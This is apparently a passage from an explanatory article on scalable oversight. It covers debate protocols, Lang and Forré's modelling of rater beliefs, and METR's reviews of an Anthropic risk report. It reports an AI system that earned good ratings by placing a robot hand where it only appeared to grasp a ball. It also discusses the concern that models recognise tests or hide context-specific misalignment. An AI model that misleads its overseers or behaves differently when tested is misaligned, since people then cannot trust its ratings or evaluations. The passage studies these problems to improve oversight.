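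However, some honest arguments now fail too. If the number is prime, all thousand claims are true, but the estimator can still give each one a probability of 99.9%. Each probability is then only slightly too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by pointing it out. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on how likely the main claim is. An argument with plenty of overlapping support can meet this condition. For instance, if a code change comes with many tests, a little doubt about each one still leaves the code likely to work.

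An honest prover needs to find only one stable way of splitting a true claim. If none exists, the protocol rejects the claim even though it is true. False claims lose on average whether or not true claims have stable splits, so the assumption that they do affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. Stability was hard to define correctly, and the definition made the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper wrong. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the mistake.

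The proofs also assume that people judge the small claims at the end correctly, and that training leads the debaters close to their best strategies. Debate can reduce only the work of examining evidence, so if neither debater has any evidence of who signed a page, their arguments can't identify the signer.

### Modelling the person who judges

The overseer's judgement has been part of the solution so far, but it can also be misleading evidence. In an early experiment, people rated videos of an AI system trying to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and the system learned from their ratings. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it, so the system received good ratings that people had meant for a real grasp.

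Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat this as an inverse problem in which the rating is the observation and the person's goal is the cause. If developers assume the person saw what really happened, they will infer from a good rating that the person wants the hand in front of the ball. If they know the person believed the hand was holding the ball, they can infer from the same rating that the person wants the ball grasped.

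In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features, and the rating is

rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …,

where b is how strongly the person believes each feature is present and r is how much the person values it. Suppose a grasped ball is worth 10 to somebody and a scratched table −4. After one video, she believes that the hand grasped the ball and left the table unharmed, so her rating is 10. After another, she believes that it grasped the ball and scratched the table, and her rating is 6. Developers who know what she believed can work out both values from these ratings, even if the hand never grasped the ball in either video.

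But suppose the camera never shows the table, and she always assumes it is unharmed. Then b₂ is always zero, so her ratings carry no information about scratches. Her dislike of them is in the null space, like the pattern of tissue that doesn't affect a scanner's readings. This is a serious problem only if the robot can scratch the table. Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the person's goal if the beliefs people form from everything they see span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. The goal can therefore be recoverable even when people see only part of each situation or misjudge it.

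But the developers must know what people believed. If the woman was only half convinced that the hand had grasped the ball, she would give it a 5, and developers who thought she was certain would conclude that grasping was worth 5 to her instead of 10. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use, let alone an exact model of their beliefs. They show that a less exact model is good enough if it can represent every goal and every pattern of ratings that the true one allows, and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

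### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Even with all these methods, there may not be enough evidence to show that a model is safe. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

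Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The argument rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected.

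METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

More access doesn't necessarily produce a clear answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR reports that much of the evidence redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers can't form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In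 a companion review of the same risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An overseer can sometimes conclude that risk is low without knowing what a model would try to do, because the model can't do much harm. That reason weakens as models become more capable.
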